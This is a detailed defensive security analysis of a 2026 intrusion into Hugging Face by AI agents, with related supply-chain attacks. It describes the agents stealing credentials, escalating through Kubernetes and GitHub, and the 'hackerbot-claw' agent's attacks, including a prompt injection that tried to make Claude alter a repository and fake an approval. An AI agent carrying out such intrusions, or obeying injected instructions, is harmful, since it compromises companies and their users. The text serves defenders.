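| Inference on pickle models or custom code | Small virtual machine with a GPU that no other customer is using | Requests and answers for that model; no internal network | None; the host supplies the model files |
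| Hosted application | gVisor or a small virtual machine for each application | Public internet; no internal network | Only those the application's owner supplies |
| Notebook | Small virtual machine for each user | Public internet, with limits on abuse; no internal network | Only the user's own |
| Image build | Small virtual machine, new for each build | Approved package sites; no internal network | None; a separate service stores the image |

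## From one worker to the internal network

A dataset converter only needs to read one upload and save one table. In July 2026, Hugging Face's converters also had cloud keys, a database password and access to the identity of the machine they ran on. The agents used these to gain administrator access to several clusters.

Delinea divides the route into twelve steps and says that ten were reads and two created new tokens. This uses "read" loosely, because its own list labels one step as code execution and four as access with stolen credentials. But Delinea is right on its main point, that the agents never had to defeat a login check. Moving through the internal network took only 271 of about 17,600 recorded actions, so a small share of the activity caused most of the damage.

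### What a file read can expose

Engineers often give a program its passwords as environment variables, because any programming language can read them and they keep the passwords out of the code. Linux presents a running program's environment as a file, which is how the agents' HDF5 dataset could return it as table rows. Reading that file reveals every value at once and leaves no record, and a fixed password keeps working until somebody replaces it. Moving the passwords to an ordinary file in the container would not help, since the same flaw could expose that file too.

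Kubernetes puts another credential, a service-account token, in a file in every pod unless the operator turns this off. The token identifies the pod to the cluster's control system, and what it allows depends on the account's permissions. A job that only converts files doesn't need the token because it has no reason to contact the control system. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* recommends turning off the automatic placement. A setting on an individual pod overrides the one on the account, so operators have to check both.

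Delinea suggests, as a rule for judging these flaws, that a file-read bug exposes at least every credential the program stores. Operators can count those credentials in advance, but Delinea believes few have.

Whether a file read is as serious as code execution depends mostly on where the stolen credentials work. If a cloud key works from any internet address, the intruder can use it without running a command on the worker. The database password stolen in July seems to have been less useful at first. The agents got it before 5 a.m. but didn't log in to the database until that evening, minutes after taking over a node, probably because the database accepted connections only from inside the internal network. A file read also can't collect credentials from the metadata service, which provides them only in response to a network request.

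Operators can limit the damage from a file read by checking where a credential is used as well as whether it is valid. Delinea reports that the agents used temporary credentials belonging to Hugging Face's nodes from the networks of two outside hosting companies, and no check blocked their use. Hugging Face has since committed to checking network origin more strictly.

Keeping anything useful to an attacker off the worker is safer still. The platform can give each conversion job temporary permission to fetch one upload and save one result, and leave database writes to a separate process, as in the two-part model converter.

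### Short-lived identities

Cloud providers offer workload identity, which lets a pod exchange its service account for temporary credentials with its own role, so nobody has to store a permanent cloud key in the pod's environment. According to Delinea, Hugging Face moved its remaining workloads to workload identity after the intrusion.

For passwords that cloud roles don't cover, such as those for databases, Tailscale describes two alternatives. A vault can hold the permanent credential and issue short-lived ones based on it, without revealing the original. Alternatively, a proxy between the worker and the database can add the password to each request, so the worker never has it. Tailscale says many companies skip such vaults because they take a lot of work to set up and maintain. Tailscale sells a proxy, and its claim that the product would have kept the agents from reading the 136 keys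 applies only to a company that had fully deployed it.

Amazon's temporary credentials can expire after as little as 15 minutes, so a key that leaks once into a log or a preview page soon becomes useless. But an intruder who still controls the worker can request a new one each time, and the agents were inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Against that intruder, narrow permissions matter more than a short lifetime, because renewing a credential that can read only one upload gives access to nothing else.

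This is a reason to give each job its own identity instead of sharing one across the whole dataset processor. A shared identity must be able to read every upload that any worker might convert, including private ones, so every worker always has that access. Separate identities need a trusted scheduler to issue them, which adds some engineering work and a small delay to each job.

### The metadata service and its hop limit

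Each node needs credentials to do its work. On Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, EKS, a node uses them to attach network interfaces and assign addresses to pods, as AWS's *Restrict the use of host networking* explains. Software on the node gets these credentials from the metadata service, which becomes a security risk when a pod can request them too.

According to Datadog's *EKS cluster allows pods to steal worker nodes' AWS credentials*, the default role of an EKS node can download every container image in the account and list the company's machines. Those images often contain the company's own code. An intruder can also exchange the node's credentials for a login to the cluster as that node.

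Amazon's metadata service has two versions. Version 1 answers a plain request, while version 2 requires the caller to obtain a session token first. The operator can limit how many network hops the reply carrying that token may travel. With a limit of one, the reply reaches software on the node but expires before it reaches a container, which is one hop further. Raising the limit to two lets the container receive the token.

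Operators have to both require version 2 and set the hop limit to one. Datadog warns that requiring version 2 is not enough by itself. The hop limit doesn't protect version 1, which has no session token.

Pods that use the node's network directly, an arrangement called host networking, are an exception because their traffic makes no extra hop. AWS notes that such pods can always reach the metadata service. An operator who relies on the hop limit therefore has to forbid host networking for any pod that opens strangers' files. Datadog recommends adding a network rule blocking the metadata address as a second layer of defense.

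Separate identities for each pod also depend on blocking pods' access to the metadata service. According to AWS, a container that can reach the service can get the node's role and may also be able to get the roles of other pods on the same node. Without the block, an operator could give every service its own limited role and still lose most of the benefit.

The default hop limit is not reliably safe. In a March blog post, wcarlsen (2026) reported that nodes may still get a hop limit of two, depending on how the operator creates the cluster. Operators also sometimes raise the limit on purpose. The software company HCL tells customers to set it to two so that pods start faster and don't get stuck waiting for disks, but this also opens the metadata service to every pod on the node. Giving the few pods that need cloud access their own role would usually be safer.

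SUSE's *Kubernetes Security Best Practices* warns that pods can reach the metadata service by default on Azure, DigitalOcean and Google's cloud too. It recommends using network rules and giving the node fewer permissions.

### The advice of 2024 and the workers of 2026

In 2024, Wiz researchers reached the metadata service from a Hugging Face inference pod. To turn the node's credentials into a cluster login, they also needed the cluster's name. After several failed guesses, they found it in a label on the machines, which Amazon lets nodes list by default. Wiz advised requiring version 2 of the metadata service, with a hop limit that stops pods from reaching it.

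Two years later, the agents used the same route from a dataset worker. noze writes that Hugging Face blocked access to the instance metadata service for pods across the whole cluster only after the July incident. The datasets library's list of permitted web addresses did not restrict the agents once they could run their own commands. Requiring version 2 of the metadata service with a hop limit of one would still have stopped them, provided the worker did not use host networking.

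It is unclear why the dataset workers were not configured as advised. Hugging Face may have required version 2 of the service on their cluster but left the limit at two. ZenML, which makes tools for machine-learning engineers, says that the agents used version 2. That would fit this explanation but doesn't prove it, because a program can use version 2 even when version 1 is still available. Or Hugging Face may have fixed only the inference cluster, where Wiz had found the problem.

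The hop limit is set on each machine, so a company can fix one group of nodes and later create another with the old default. Amazon lets customers set a safe default for all new machines in a region, which Datadog recommends. Datadog also points to a free tool that starts a pod and tests whether it can reach the service. Running it regularly is more reliable than checking settings, because it tests the access an intruder would have.

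### From a node to the whole cluster

Kubernetes normally lets a node read only the secrets of the pods assigned to it, which is consistent with one of the agents being refused when it asked for more. But a node also has to supply its pods with service-account tokens, so it can request those tokens. An attacker with the node's identity can therefore gain the permissions of any pod on it, including the most powerful one.

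At Hugging Face, that pod belonged to the storage driver. A storage driver has to run on every node that attaches disks, so engineers can't keep it off the nodes that run dataset workers. Because the driver's account could create pods anywhere, compromising a single node, even one that ran only converters, was enough to threaten the whole cluster. The agents obtained tokens for that account that were valid for 24 hours.

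The remedy is to cut the driver's permissions. Kubernetes recommends running powerful pods that don't have to run everywhere on separate nodes from pods that handle untrusted material. AWS recommends a separate node role for each class of work, with no permission to read application data.

Permissions in Kubernetes are easy to misjudge, because some of them allow much more than their names suggest:

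| Permission | What it allows in practice |
|---|---|
| List secrets | Read the contents of the secrets as well as their names |
| Create pods in a namespace (a named division of a cluster) | Use the secrets and service accounts in that namespace |
| Create persistent volumes | Attach a node's file system to a pod |
| Create service-account tokens | Act as an existing service account |
| "Get" on a node's proxy | Run commands in every pod on the node, without audit logging or admission control |
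| Change a namespace's labels | Relax the rules on which pods may run there |

The table follows the Kubernetes guidance. Its fifth row is especially easy to misread because "get" normally means permission to view something. A reviewer who approved it as read-only access would have granted remote control of the node's pods.

### Refusing privileged pods

A privileged pod can take control of the node it runs on, so permission to create one gives nearly as much access as a login to the node. Kubernetes can refuse such pods through admission control, using either of two sets of rules. "Baseline" blocks the best-known dangerous settings, including privileged mode, host networking and access to the node's files. "Restricted" adds limits such as a ban on running as root. Most dataset converters should be able to run under "Restricted".

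Such a rule would have made the agents' next step in July harder, but it might not have been enough. Storage drivers generally need privileged access, so a cluster has to exempt the namespace they run in. An account that can create pods in any namespace can create a privileged pod in the exempt one, so the operator also has to limit where the account can create pods.

Labels on each namespace determine which set of rules applies there. Anyone who can edit the labels can weaken the rules, so ordinary service accounts should not be able to edit them either.

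### Secret stores

The production secret object, with 136 keys, was the largest single set of credentials the agents obtained. Kubernetes grants access to a secret object as a whole, so a program that needs one key can also read the other 135. Teams build such objects gradually, because when a new service needs a key, adding a line to an object that is already connected takes less time than creating a new one with its own permissions.

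Splitting the object helps only if different accounts can read different parts. If one account can read all ten parts, an intruder needs ten reads instead of one, which a program can do almost as easily. The agents could also create pods anywhere in the cluster, so they could have attached secrets from any namespace. At that point, smaller objects alone would probably not have protected Hugging Face. They would have helped more against an intruder who controlled one service and had not yet reached the storage driver.

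A large store of keys also makes recovery more work. Hugging Face could not be sure which keys the agents had copied or would use, so it replaced credentials even on clusters they had never entered. It also wiped and rebuilt a core cluster as a precaution. Delinea attributes this extra work to long-lived, shared keys. Its argument is persuasive, although Delinea sells the alternative to such keys.

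### Signing keys

Many systems accept an identity token if it carries a valid digital signature. An intruder who steals a token can act as one user or service until the token expires, but one who steals a signing key can create new tokens for any identity the system accepts. These forged tokens have valid signatures, so checking the signature can't distinguish them from real ones.

Replacing a signing key is disruptive because every system that checks tokens needs the new key, and every token signed with the old key stops working once the company withdraws that key. Companies are therefore tempted to postpone the replacement, which leaves the same key in use for years.

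Delinea recommends putting the key in a separate signing service. Programs can request signed tokens from the service but cannot read the key. An intruder who takes over a program can still request tokens, so the service has to restrict which identities each program may ask for. It can also record each request. The intruder's access ends when the company shuts out the compromised program, whereas an intruder who has copied the key can sign tokens from anywhere until the company replaces it.

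### Private-network keys

Hugging Face's key for adding build machines to its private network was reusable. This is convenient when a company often starts and discards build machines, but anyone who copied the key could add their own machines to the network.

Tailscale says the agents enrolled 181 machines in its service. Since Tailscale runs it and could presumably check, this supports Delinea's reading of the disputed figure over noze's. Most of the enrolments came from the Modal customer's container, so there were probably far fewer than 181 separate computers involved.

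Although no flaw in its software was involved, Tailscale writes that "we should have been able to prevent it anyway" and proposes replacing the stored key with workload identity. A build machine would prove its identity with a short-lived token from the system that started it, so the secret store would hold no permanent key. Single-use keys are a partial remedy for companies that can't do this yet, because a copy of a used key doesn't work.

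A narrower network rule could have limited build machines to the few services each build needs, instead of letting them reach the internal test networks. The rule would not have stopped the enrolment, but the agents would have joined a much smaller network.

### Brokers and the system:masters group

A large company may run many clusters. A broker is a service that accepts connections from staff and programs and passes them to the right cluster, so users do not have to manage a separate login for each one. Because the broker must be able to enter every cluster, it is a very attractive target.

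According to Anzenna, a security company, one request to Hugging Face's broker returned the full list of clusters behind it, with their addresses and certificates. The list granted no access, because the certificates only let a client check that it has reached the right cluster. A far worse weakness was that the broker's shared credential belonged to a Kubernetes group called system:masters.

Kubernetes usually checks each request against a list of permissions, but it allows every request from members of the system:masters group without this check. Tenable's *5.1.7 Avoid use of system:masters group* explains that this exception is hard-coded in the Kubernetes API server, so an administrator can't reduce a member's access by deleting permissions. Some companies add an outside service that approves or rejects requests, but Kubernetes never sends it requests from this group.

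Careful permissions elsewhere therefore do not limit an account in system:masters. Admission control still applies, so a ban on privileged pods would block the account at first, but it can edit the labels or settings that impose the ban and then create the pod.

Aqua Security, which sells container-security products, points out that Kubernetes cannot revoke a client certificate. If an intruder steals one that names system:masters, the cluster's operator has to either wait for it to expire or replace the certificate authority that issued it, which disrupts everything else that relies on that authority. Public accounts of the July intrusion do not establish whether the broker's credential was a certificate.

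Sharing a credential also makes a theft harder to investigate because, as Delinea notes, the logs don't show which cluster's copy was used. Hugging Face shut the broker down and began rebuilding it.

A safer broker would hold a different credential for each cluster, with only the permissions its users need there. Better still, it would pass on the identity of the person or program making the request, so that each cluster could apply its own access rules. The system:masters group is useful mainly when a new cluster has no working permissions yet, and Tenable advises against using it afterwards. AWS's *Identity and Access Management* describes a separate access system through which companies on Amazon's service can manage administrators and later revoke or narrow their rights.

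The proxy that Tailscale recommends for database passwords is also a kind of broker. It usefully removes credentials from workers but concentrates them in one place. Whether this is safer than keeping passwords on workers depends on whether the proxy checks each client's rights before it inserts a password.

### Closing the network by default

In a new Kubernetes cluster, any pod can usually contact any other pod and the internet. AWS recommends starting with a rule that blocks all traffic into and out of a namespace, then allowing the connections its programs need. A dataset worker might need only the queue, the storage system and a service that accepts finished tables. Kubernetes accepts such a rule even if the cluster's network software doesn't enforce it, so operators should test that a forbidden connection fails.

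At Hugging Face, the agents got into the dataset viewer's database, but their connection to the main production database of the Hub, the company's public site, timed out twice. The Hub's database was on a private link and accepted only listed addresses. Even with a password, the agents could not have connected to it from where they were.

Cloud permissions also blocked parts of the attack without anyone needing to notice it. Delinea reports that Hugging Face's rules denied every attempt to change cloud resources with the node's role, as well as 84 operations involving the credential store and cluster keys.

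Outbound rules are harder to make complete, because forbidden data can leave through a permitted destination. The agents sent some of their output through Hugging Face's own interface and stored it in datasets they controlled. When direct connections were blocked, they used a public Space to relay traffic, according to noze. A worker that can reach the platform's public website can therefore reach the outside world through it. Instead of the whole site, the worker should have access to a narrow internal service that accepts one result for one job.

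### A calculation of blast radius

To compare these controls, suppose a worker can read 6 credentials and can get a seventh, the node's identity, from the metadata service. The node's identity opens a store of 100 keys, one of which gives administrative access to 5 other clusters. An intruder on the worker can then obtain 6 + 1 + 100 = 107 credentials and control 5 other clusters.

| Change | Credentials exposed | Further clusters exposed |
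|---|---|---|
| None | 6 + 1 + 100 = 107 | 5 |
| Remove the worker's own credentials | 1 + 100 = 101 | 5 |
| Block the metadata service | 6 | 0 |
| Split the store into ten | 6 + 1 + 10 = 17 | 5 or 0 |
| Use a separate credential for each cluster | 107 | 1 |
| Split the store and separate the cluster credentials | 17 | 1 or 0 |

The figures rest on several assumptions:

- The worker's 6 credentials do not open the store or another cluster, and the metadata service is the only route to the node's identity. A kernel flaw that let the intruder escape the container would break the second part.
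- Each part of the divided store holds 10 keys, and the node can open only one part. If that part contains the cluster key, all 5 clusters are still exposed.
- With separate cluster credentials, the store keeps the key to one cluster in place of the shared key. The keys to the other four are somewhere the intruder can't reach.
- The count stops when the intruder enters a cluster. It leaves out the secrets inside those 5 clusters, so the real total would be higher.

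Blocking the metadata service and removing the worker's own credentials would together leave the intruder with nothing. Blocking the metadata service gives the best result of any single change because it cuts the route near its start. Removing the credentials shows a smaller benefit in the table, but it protects against a file read, which can't use the metadata service.

The totals also count every credential equally, although some enable more damage than others. Delinea attributes most of what followed at Hugging Face to two of the 136 keys, the private-network key and the broker's credential. An operator with limited time should first find the few keys that give access to other systems and move them out of the store.

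The lower rows matter when the first barrier fails. If somebody creates a new group of nodes with the old hop limit, the metadata block no longer covers the workers on them, perhaps without anyone noticing. The intruder then regains access to 107 credentials and 5 clusters if the company has made no other change, but only 17 credentials and at most one cluster if it has also divided its store and separated its cluster credentials.

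## From the internal network to source control

On 11 July 2026 the agents found a private key for Hugging Face's code repositories in the company's production cluster. According to OpenAI, the key was in a secret object called prod-hub-secs, which, judging by its name, served the Hub. About 27 hours later, the agents listed every repository that Hugging Face's GitHub App could open.

Production systems often hold credentials for source control, even though a website can run without being able to change its own source code. A server may use them to download a private library when it starts. Some companies store their cluster settings in a repository, and a program in the cluster checks it for changes. Bots update outdated packages and post test results.

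AI coding agents have added to this traffic. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) describes a GitHub service that gives these agents read-only access by default and makes changes through a separate job with its own permissions. These protections do not cover workflows whose owners grant write permission directly or add custom jobs.

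Most of these tasks need only read access, and many need only one repository. OpenAI's report doesn't explain why the Hub's secrets included a key with write access. An ordinary reason would be to run a bot that opens pull requests, and one of the repositories the agents copied is called moon-bot.

### How a machine logs in to GitHub

GitHub offers several kinds of credential, which differ in how much a thief would gain and for how long:

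| Credential | What it can reach | How long it lasts | How to cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic personal token | Every repository its owner can open, within broad categories of access | Until a date the owner chose, or indefinitely | Delete the token |
| Fine-grained personal token | Selected repositories, with a separate setting for each permission | The same, though a company can set a maximum | Delete the token |
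| Deploy key | One repository, read-only unless somebody grants write access | Indefinitely | Delete the key from the repository |
| GitHub App | The repositories where a company installed it, with the permissions it approved | Private key: indefinitely. Tokens made with it: one hour | Delete the key, or suspend or uninstall the App |
| Identity federation | Whatever the receiving service's rule allows | Usually minutes or hours | Change or delete the rule |

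A server that uses a personal token acts as the employee who created it. A classic token is the riskiest choice for a server because it gives access to every repository the employee can open, even if that is 300 repositories and the server needs only one. The automation also stops working when the employee leaves.

Personal credentials can be hard to revoke completely. A developer writing on DEV Community traced a theft to a GitHub token from January 2026 that still worked after he had wiped and rebuilt both his computers in May. GitHub had issued a separate token for each machine and login under a single authorisation, and replacing some left the others valid. This is one person's account, but any company that assumes cleaning a compromised machine also revokes its tokens could have the same problem.

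A deploy key is a good choice for a server that only has to download one repository. However, it has no expiry date and keeps working after the person who created it has left. A program that needs access to twenty repositories needs twenty keys, which tempts engineers to use a personal token instead.

GitHub Apps suit larger automation. A program signs a short statement with the App's private key, and GitHub checks the signature and returns an installation token. These tokens expire after one hour, including those in the new format that GitHub phased in between April and October 2026, according to GitHub (2026). The program can also request a token limited to some of the App's repositories or permissions.

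A token's short lifetime doesn't help if the thief has the private key, because the thief can use it to make new tokens, as with a stolen signing key. At Hugging Face, the agents listed the repositories almost two hours before the recorded download, which is longer than any single token lasts. GitHub recommends keeping the key in a vault that only allows signing, and Delinea proposes the same for identity-signing keys.

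### Federation works mainly in one direction

Identity federation is workload identity between different companies' systems, again without a stored key. It already works well for GitHub build jobs that need to log in to an outside service. Anthropic's *Use WIF with GitHub Actions* explains the exchange. The job requests a signed identity token from GitHub, which names the repository and the branch or event that started the job. The outside service checks those details against a rule and, if they match, returns a short-lived access token.

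The identity token is fairly harmless by itself. According to TestLens' *OpenID Connect Support for Authenticating Workflows* (2026), it gives no access to the repository, unlike the temporary token that GitHub supplies to every job.

BuiltWithCaffeine's *GitHub Actions OIDC* (2026) recommends that the rule identify repositories by their permanent numbers rather than their names. If a company renames or deletes a repository, a stranger might register the old name and satisfy a rule that checks only names.

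Hugging Face needed the opposite arrangement, in which a production server proves its identity to GitHub. In October 2026, GitHub said it planned to add workload federation for Apps, which would presumably make this possible. Until then, a company can run a small broker that checks a server's identity and issues it an App token with limited access. The broker must hold the App's private key, but ordinary production systems don't need it.

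### What reading the code exposes

Source code often contains passwords left in by mistake. Deleting them from the current version doesn't remove them from the history, because Git, the system underneath GitHub, keeps every earlier version. OpenAI says the agents took the full history of moon-bot. The other three repositories were moon-landing, workloads and xetcas. Hugging Face staff have publicly used the name moon-landing for the Hub's code.

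An intruder who reads the code can also learn how the company's systems fit together, including internal addresses, which services trust each other and which checks a request has to pass. This information may stay useful for longer than a stolen key, because a company can replace a key in minutes but may need months to change its architecture. When the Swarm traces team prepared to publish the agents' scripts, Hugging Face asked it to remove all details of the company's internal infrastructure, even though the stolen keys no longer worked.

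The 2025 breach of Salesloft, an American sales-software company, shows how far an intruder can get after reaching source control. Between March and June, an intruder with access to Salesloft's GitHub account downloaded several repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows. The intruder later entered the cloud environment of Drift, Salesloft's chatbot, and stole the tokens that connected it to customers' other software. Google's security researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations were affected. Salesloft did not publicly explain how the intruder got into the cloud environment, so the credential used may not have come from the stolen code.

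### Why an unmerged change can matter

A change on a separate branch doesn't reach customers. But many projects automatically build and test each branch or pull request, so the author of the change can run code on the company's build machines before anyone has read it.

GitHub restricts that code differently depending on where it comes from. Outsiders normally propose changes from a fork, their own copy of the repository. GitHub gives jobs for these pull requests a read-only token and no stored secrets by default, and TestLens notes that GitHub doesn't issue them identity tokens either. A project can also require a maintainer to approve these jobs before they run. A pull request from a branch inside the repository normally avoids these restrictions because only someone with write access could have created the branch.

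An intruder who steals a credential with write access has the same access to the build system as a trusted insider, even if every merge needs a reviewer. This is probably why the agents' draft pull request at Hugging Face started a build without anyone's approval.

Some projects remove the distinction by mistake. sysdesign-wiki's *When an AI agent came knocking* (2026), which summarises an account by the monitoring company Datadog, reports a campaign by hackerbot-claw, a self-described AI agent. The agent opened 16 pull requests in nine repositories belonging to six organisations between 27 February and 2 March 2026. Datadog detected attacks on two of its own repositories.

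The agent had more success with awesome-go, a popular list of Go software. The project's automation ran code from outside pull requests with the project's own permissions. According to StepSecurity, which sells protection for build systems, the agent's code obtained a token with `contents:write` and `pull-requests:write`. The GitHub App at Hugging Face had the same two permissions, but here an outsider obtained them without first stealing a credential. StepSecurity says the agent could have used the token to merge changes, but does not say that it merged any.

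### What the App at Hugging Face could do

noze names contents:write and pull_requests:write as the permissions of the compromised App. They sound modest, but together they cover most of a programmer's daily work:

| Action | contents:write | pull_requests:write |
|---|---|---|
| Download code and its history | Yes | No |
| Create a branch or add changes to a colleague's branch | Yes | No |
| Create a tag (a label that marks a version) or a release | Yes | No |
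| Open, edit or close a pull request | No | Yes |
| Submit a review that approves somebody else's pull request | No | Yes |
| Merge a pull request, if the branch rules allow it | Yes | No |

On a branch with no protection, contents:write is enough to change the main code directly. The App would not even need a pull request.

These two permissions do not let an App change workflow files, which contain the build system's instructions. GitHub requires a separate permission for that. If noze's list is complete, the agents could not have rewritten Hugging Face's workflows with this App. They could still change the code that an existing workflow runs. Hatagale reports in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* that they tried to make a change of this kind to a file that runs automatically during a build, so that it would read the build machine's own token. The attempt failed.

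GitHub's approval process would not necessarily draw attention to an App like this. GitHub now requires an organisation owner's approval for organisation-wide permissions, repository administration and the creation of new repositories, but not for the ability to rewrite code. A repository administrator can therefore install an App with both of the July permissions on that repository, unless the company has restricted installation to owners. It is not known who approved Hugging Face's App.

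GitHub has narrowed some other permissions. Until October 2026, an App that only needed to create repositories also had to have the right to delete and transfer them. But one of the new permissions lets automation add a repository to any App installation in the organisation. An intruder with that permission could give a compromised App access to code it couldn't previously open.

### Controls between a change and a release

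**Branch rules** can forbid direct changes to the main branch and require a pull request with one or more approvals. But if an approval remains valid after further changes, an intruder with a stolen App can add code to someone else's approved pull request and merge it. GitHub can prevent this by cancelling old approvals or by requiring someone other than the last contributor to approve the final version.

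Automated reviews are another weak point. An App cannot approve a pull request that it opened, but it may be able to approve one that an intruder opened with a second stolen identity. Requiring approval from code owners, the people or teams responsible for particular files, blocks this attack on the files they cover.

Exceptions can cancel all of these protections. Companies often let a release bot bypass the rules so that it can update version numbers, and whoever steals the bot's key gets the same exemption. GitHub also lets Apps installed across an enterprise manage branch rules, requests to bypass them and lists of permitted network addresses. An App with write access to code should never also have those permissions, because an intruder who controlled it could remove the rules before changing the code.

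**Protecting workflow files** matters because a few added lines can give a job new permissions. wshoffner.dev's *Anatomy of a GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack Targeting MCP Repos* describes a 28-line pull request from April 2026 that was presented as adding a harmless check. The new workflow also included permission to request the identity tokens used in federation. The developer who received it traced the operation to more than 250 repositories and at least 64 fake accounts run by one organisation. These findings come from a single maintainer's investigation. Whatever the organisation intended, if a maintainer merged the file, jobs the organisation had designed could identify themselves as the victim's repository to any service whose rule accepted it.

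A company can make its security team the code owner of the folder that holds workflow files. That wouldn't have blocked the change Hatagale describes, because tests and build scripts are ordinary code in other folders.

**Approval before release** helps when earlier controls fail. GitHub lets a company tie publishing credentials to a protected environment and withhold them from a job until a named reviewer approves. *Trusted publishing for GitHub Actions* (Arderne, 2026) describes how Trigger.dev, a service that runs background tasks for programmers, uses federation in this way. A customer can limit deployment to one branch or to an environment with required reviewers, and production refuses any deployment started by a pull request.

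Tags need protection rules too. Many projects publish a release whenever someone creates a version tag, and the `contents:write` permission allows this. If a project protects only its main branch, an intruder with that permission could tag an unreviewed change and trigger a release from it.

### Which controls Hugging Face had

The public record answers this only in part:

| Control | What is known about July 2026 |
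|---|---|
| Network limits on access to the code | In place, but the agents got around them |
| Required review on the main branch | Not stated |
| Protected workflow files | Not stated, though the App apparently had no permission to change them |
| Approval before a build runs | Absent or ineffective for the agents' pull request |
| Limits on what a build can do | Some were in place, but their details are not public |
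| Approval before release | Not stated |

OpenAI says the agents used Hugging Face's private network to get around network protections on the code repositories. GitHub lets companies restrict access to private code to listed addresses, and Hugging Face was probably using such a list. The list would block anyone using a stolen key from an unlisted address, but the cluster secrets that held the repository key also held a key to the private network. The protections would have been stronger if the same intruder could not have reached both keys.

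Delinea writes that "execution policies", which it doesn't name, blocked the agents' attempt to compromise the build pipeline, while OpenAI says that the build ran and contacted a network address. Both can be true if the policies let the job start but blocked its access to the token that Hatagale says the agents wanted. OpenAI's account of what ran is specific, so it would be wrong to read Delinea's sentence as meaning that the pipeline never executed the agents' code.

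The fact that the pull request was never merged is weak evidence that the repository had good branch rules. OpenAI does not say who closed it or whether the agents tried to merge it. It was also a draft, which GitHub won't merge until somebody marks it as ready. The agents may have opened it only to trigger the build. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that "'No unauthorized package shipped' doesn't mean 'no write access existed.'" Hugging Face could settle much of this by publishing the rules that applied to the repository that day.

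### Other thefts of source-control credentials

CircleCI builds and tests code for other companies, which requires access to their repositories. In December 2022, malware on an engineer's laptop stole a login session that had already passed two-factor authentication. The intruder used the session to copy customers' tokens, keys and other secrets. CircleCI had encrypted the data, but the intruder also took the encryption keys from a running program.

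CircleCI got its first warning from a customer who noticed suspicious use of a GitHub token on 29 December 2022. On 4 January 2023 it told all its customers to replace every secret they had stored with it, and within three days it had replaced their GitHub tokens itself. By mid-January, fewer than five customers had reported unauthorised access to other systems as a result. That figure is probably too low, because it depended on customers finding the intrusion in their own logs. CircleCI did not say how many repositories were exposed.

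In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular build tool, which collected credentials from the computers of people who installed them. The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make private repositories public. Wiz counted about 6,700 exposed repositories across 480 accounts, most of which belonged to organisations. Many of the stolen credentials were developers' own logins rather than service credentials, which is a further argument against running servers on personal tokens.

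In late February 2026, an attacker stole a privileged token from the build automation of Trivy, Aqua Security's open-source security scanner. Aqua replaced its credentials, but not all at once, and later said the attacker may have seen the new ones. On 22 March, an intruder renamed all 44 of Aqua's internal repositories and made them public in about two minutes. The intruder apparently used a service account with access to both the company's public and internal GitHub organisations.

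A separate account for each organisation would have limited the damage. Aqua also needed to revoke every old credential before issuing new ones, because an intruder who can still read a system will also see the replacements. Before the internal code became public, attackers had used the access they kept to publish a tampered version of Trivy.

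## From source control to published software and models

Many companies run the security scanner Trivy inside their build pipelines, on machines that also hold publishing credentials. On 19 March 2026, attackers released a tampered version of Trivy that searched those machines for secrets. By 27 March, attackers had published malicious releases of two Python packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links both to the Trivy attack.

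### From a trigger to a published package

A GitHub workflow is a file that lists jobs and the events that start them. A release usually involves the steps below, and outsiders may be able to influence any step except the last.

1. **Trigger.** Somebody opens a pull request, merges a change or creates a version tag. Anyone can open a pull request on a public project, and some workflows also respond to comments.
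2. **Checkout.** The job downloads the code, which may be a stranger's if a pull request started the job.
3. **Tools.** The job downloads the packages that the project depends on. It also downloads actions, which are ready-made workflow steps that other people write and maintain.
4. **Cache.** To save time, the job reuses files that earlier jobs stored.
5. **Build and test.** The machine runs the project's scripts and much of what it has downloaded. If the project keeps one machine for many jobs, an earlier job may have left something behind.
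6. **Publication.** The job identifies itself to a registry and uploads the artifact. PyPI is the main registry for Python packages, and npm is the main one for JavaScript.

A build worker that does all of this in one job has the same problem as Hugging Face's dataset workers in July 2026, which opened strangers' files while holding cloud keys and a database password. The build worker's credential may be more valuable, because it can publish software under the company's name.

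The dataset worker and the build machine share some bugs. At Microsoft and Datadog, the hackerbot-claw agent hid commands in the name of a branch or a file. The workflow pasted the name into a command line, and the build machine ran the hidden commands, much as the dataset worker evaluated a template in a field meant for a number. Sharma (2026) reports in *hackerbot-claw* that Datadog deployed fixes within nine hours, including passing such names to the script as plain data.

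A platform can block code execution on its dataset workers but not on its build workers, which have to run code. Most build jobs, however, don't need a publishing credential. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) advisory *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026) recommends separating test jobs from release jobs and giving automation read-only access by default. The two-part model converter follows the same principle.

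### Code from strangers

Most projects on GitHub use build machines that GitHub creates for one job and then deletes. PyTorch also used its own machines, which it reused from one job to the next. DevClass notes that GitHub advises against this for public repositories because code from one job can remain on the machine.

Security researchers Adnan Khan and John Stawinski demonstrated the danger in work published in January 2024. They first fixed a typo in PyTorch's repository. That made them contributors, and PyTorch's settings let contributors' later pull requests run without approval (Willison, 2024). Their code could then stay on a build machine while other jobs used it. PyTorch's workflows used cloud keys for uploading releases and several GitHub tokens. According to Praetorian, the company behind the research, this access was enough to change PyTorch's main branch and upload malicious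 releases.

The researchers recommended requiring approval for every outside collaborator, not only first-time contributors. Using a new machine for each job would also have stopped their code from persisting after a job ended, though not from running.

Several of the hackerbot-claw agent's attacks in February and March 2026 exploited `pull_request_target`, a trigger that runs a job with the project's own permissions when a stranger proposes a change. The agent therefore didn't need to become a contributor first. Projects use the trigger for harmless tasks such as labelling pull requests, but it becomes dangerous when the job also downloads and runs the stranger's code.

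Sharma lists seven target repositories, but says in one place that the agent's code ran in at least four of them and in another that it ran in at least six. The higher figure is less certain because the evidence for Microsoft and Datadog is mainly an unexplained delay of more than two minutes in each build log.

Trivy suffered the most damage. Nineteen minutes after the agent's code ran in a Trivy build, the intruder was using the stolen token to change the repository directly. The intruder made it private, deleted years of releases and uploaded a suspicious file to a marketplace for editor extensions. Aqua removed the faulty workflow but did not replace every credential, which made possible the attack three weeks later.

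The ambient-code project used the language model Claude to review pull requests. The agent replaced the model's instruction file with text telling it to alter the repository and post a false approval. Claude refused both attempts and warned the maintainers. The project had also restricted Claude to a few commands for reading and commenting on pull requests. This restriction is more dependable than the model's refusal because it works even if a model follows malicious instructions.

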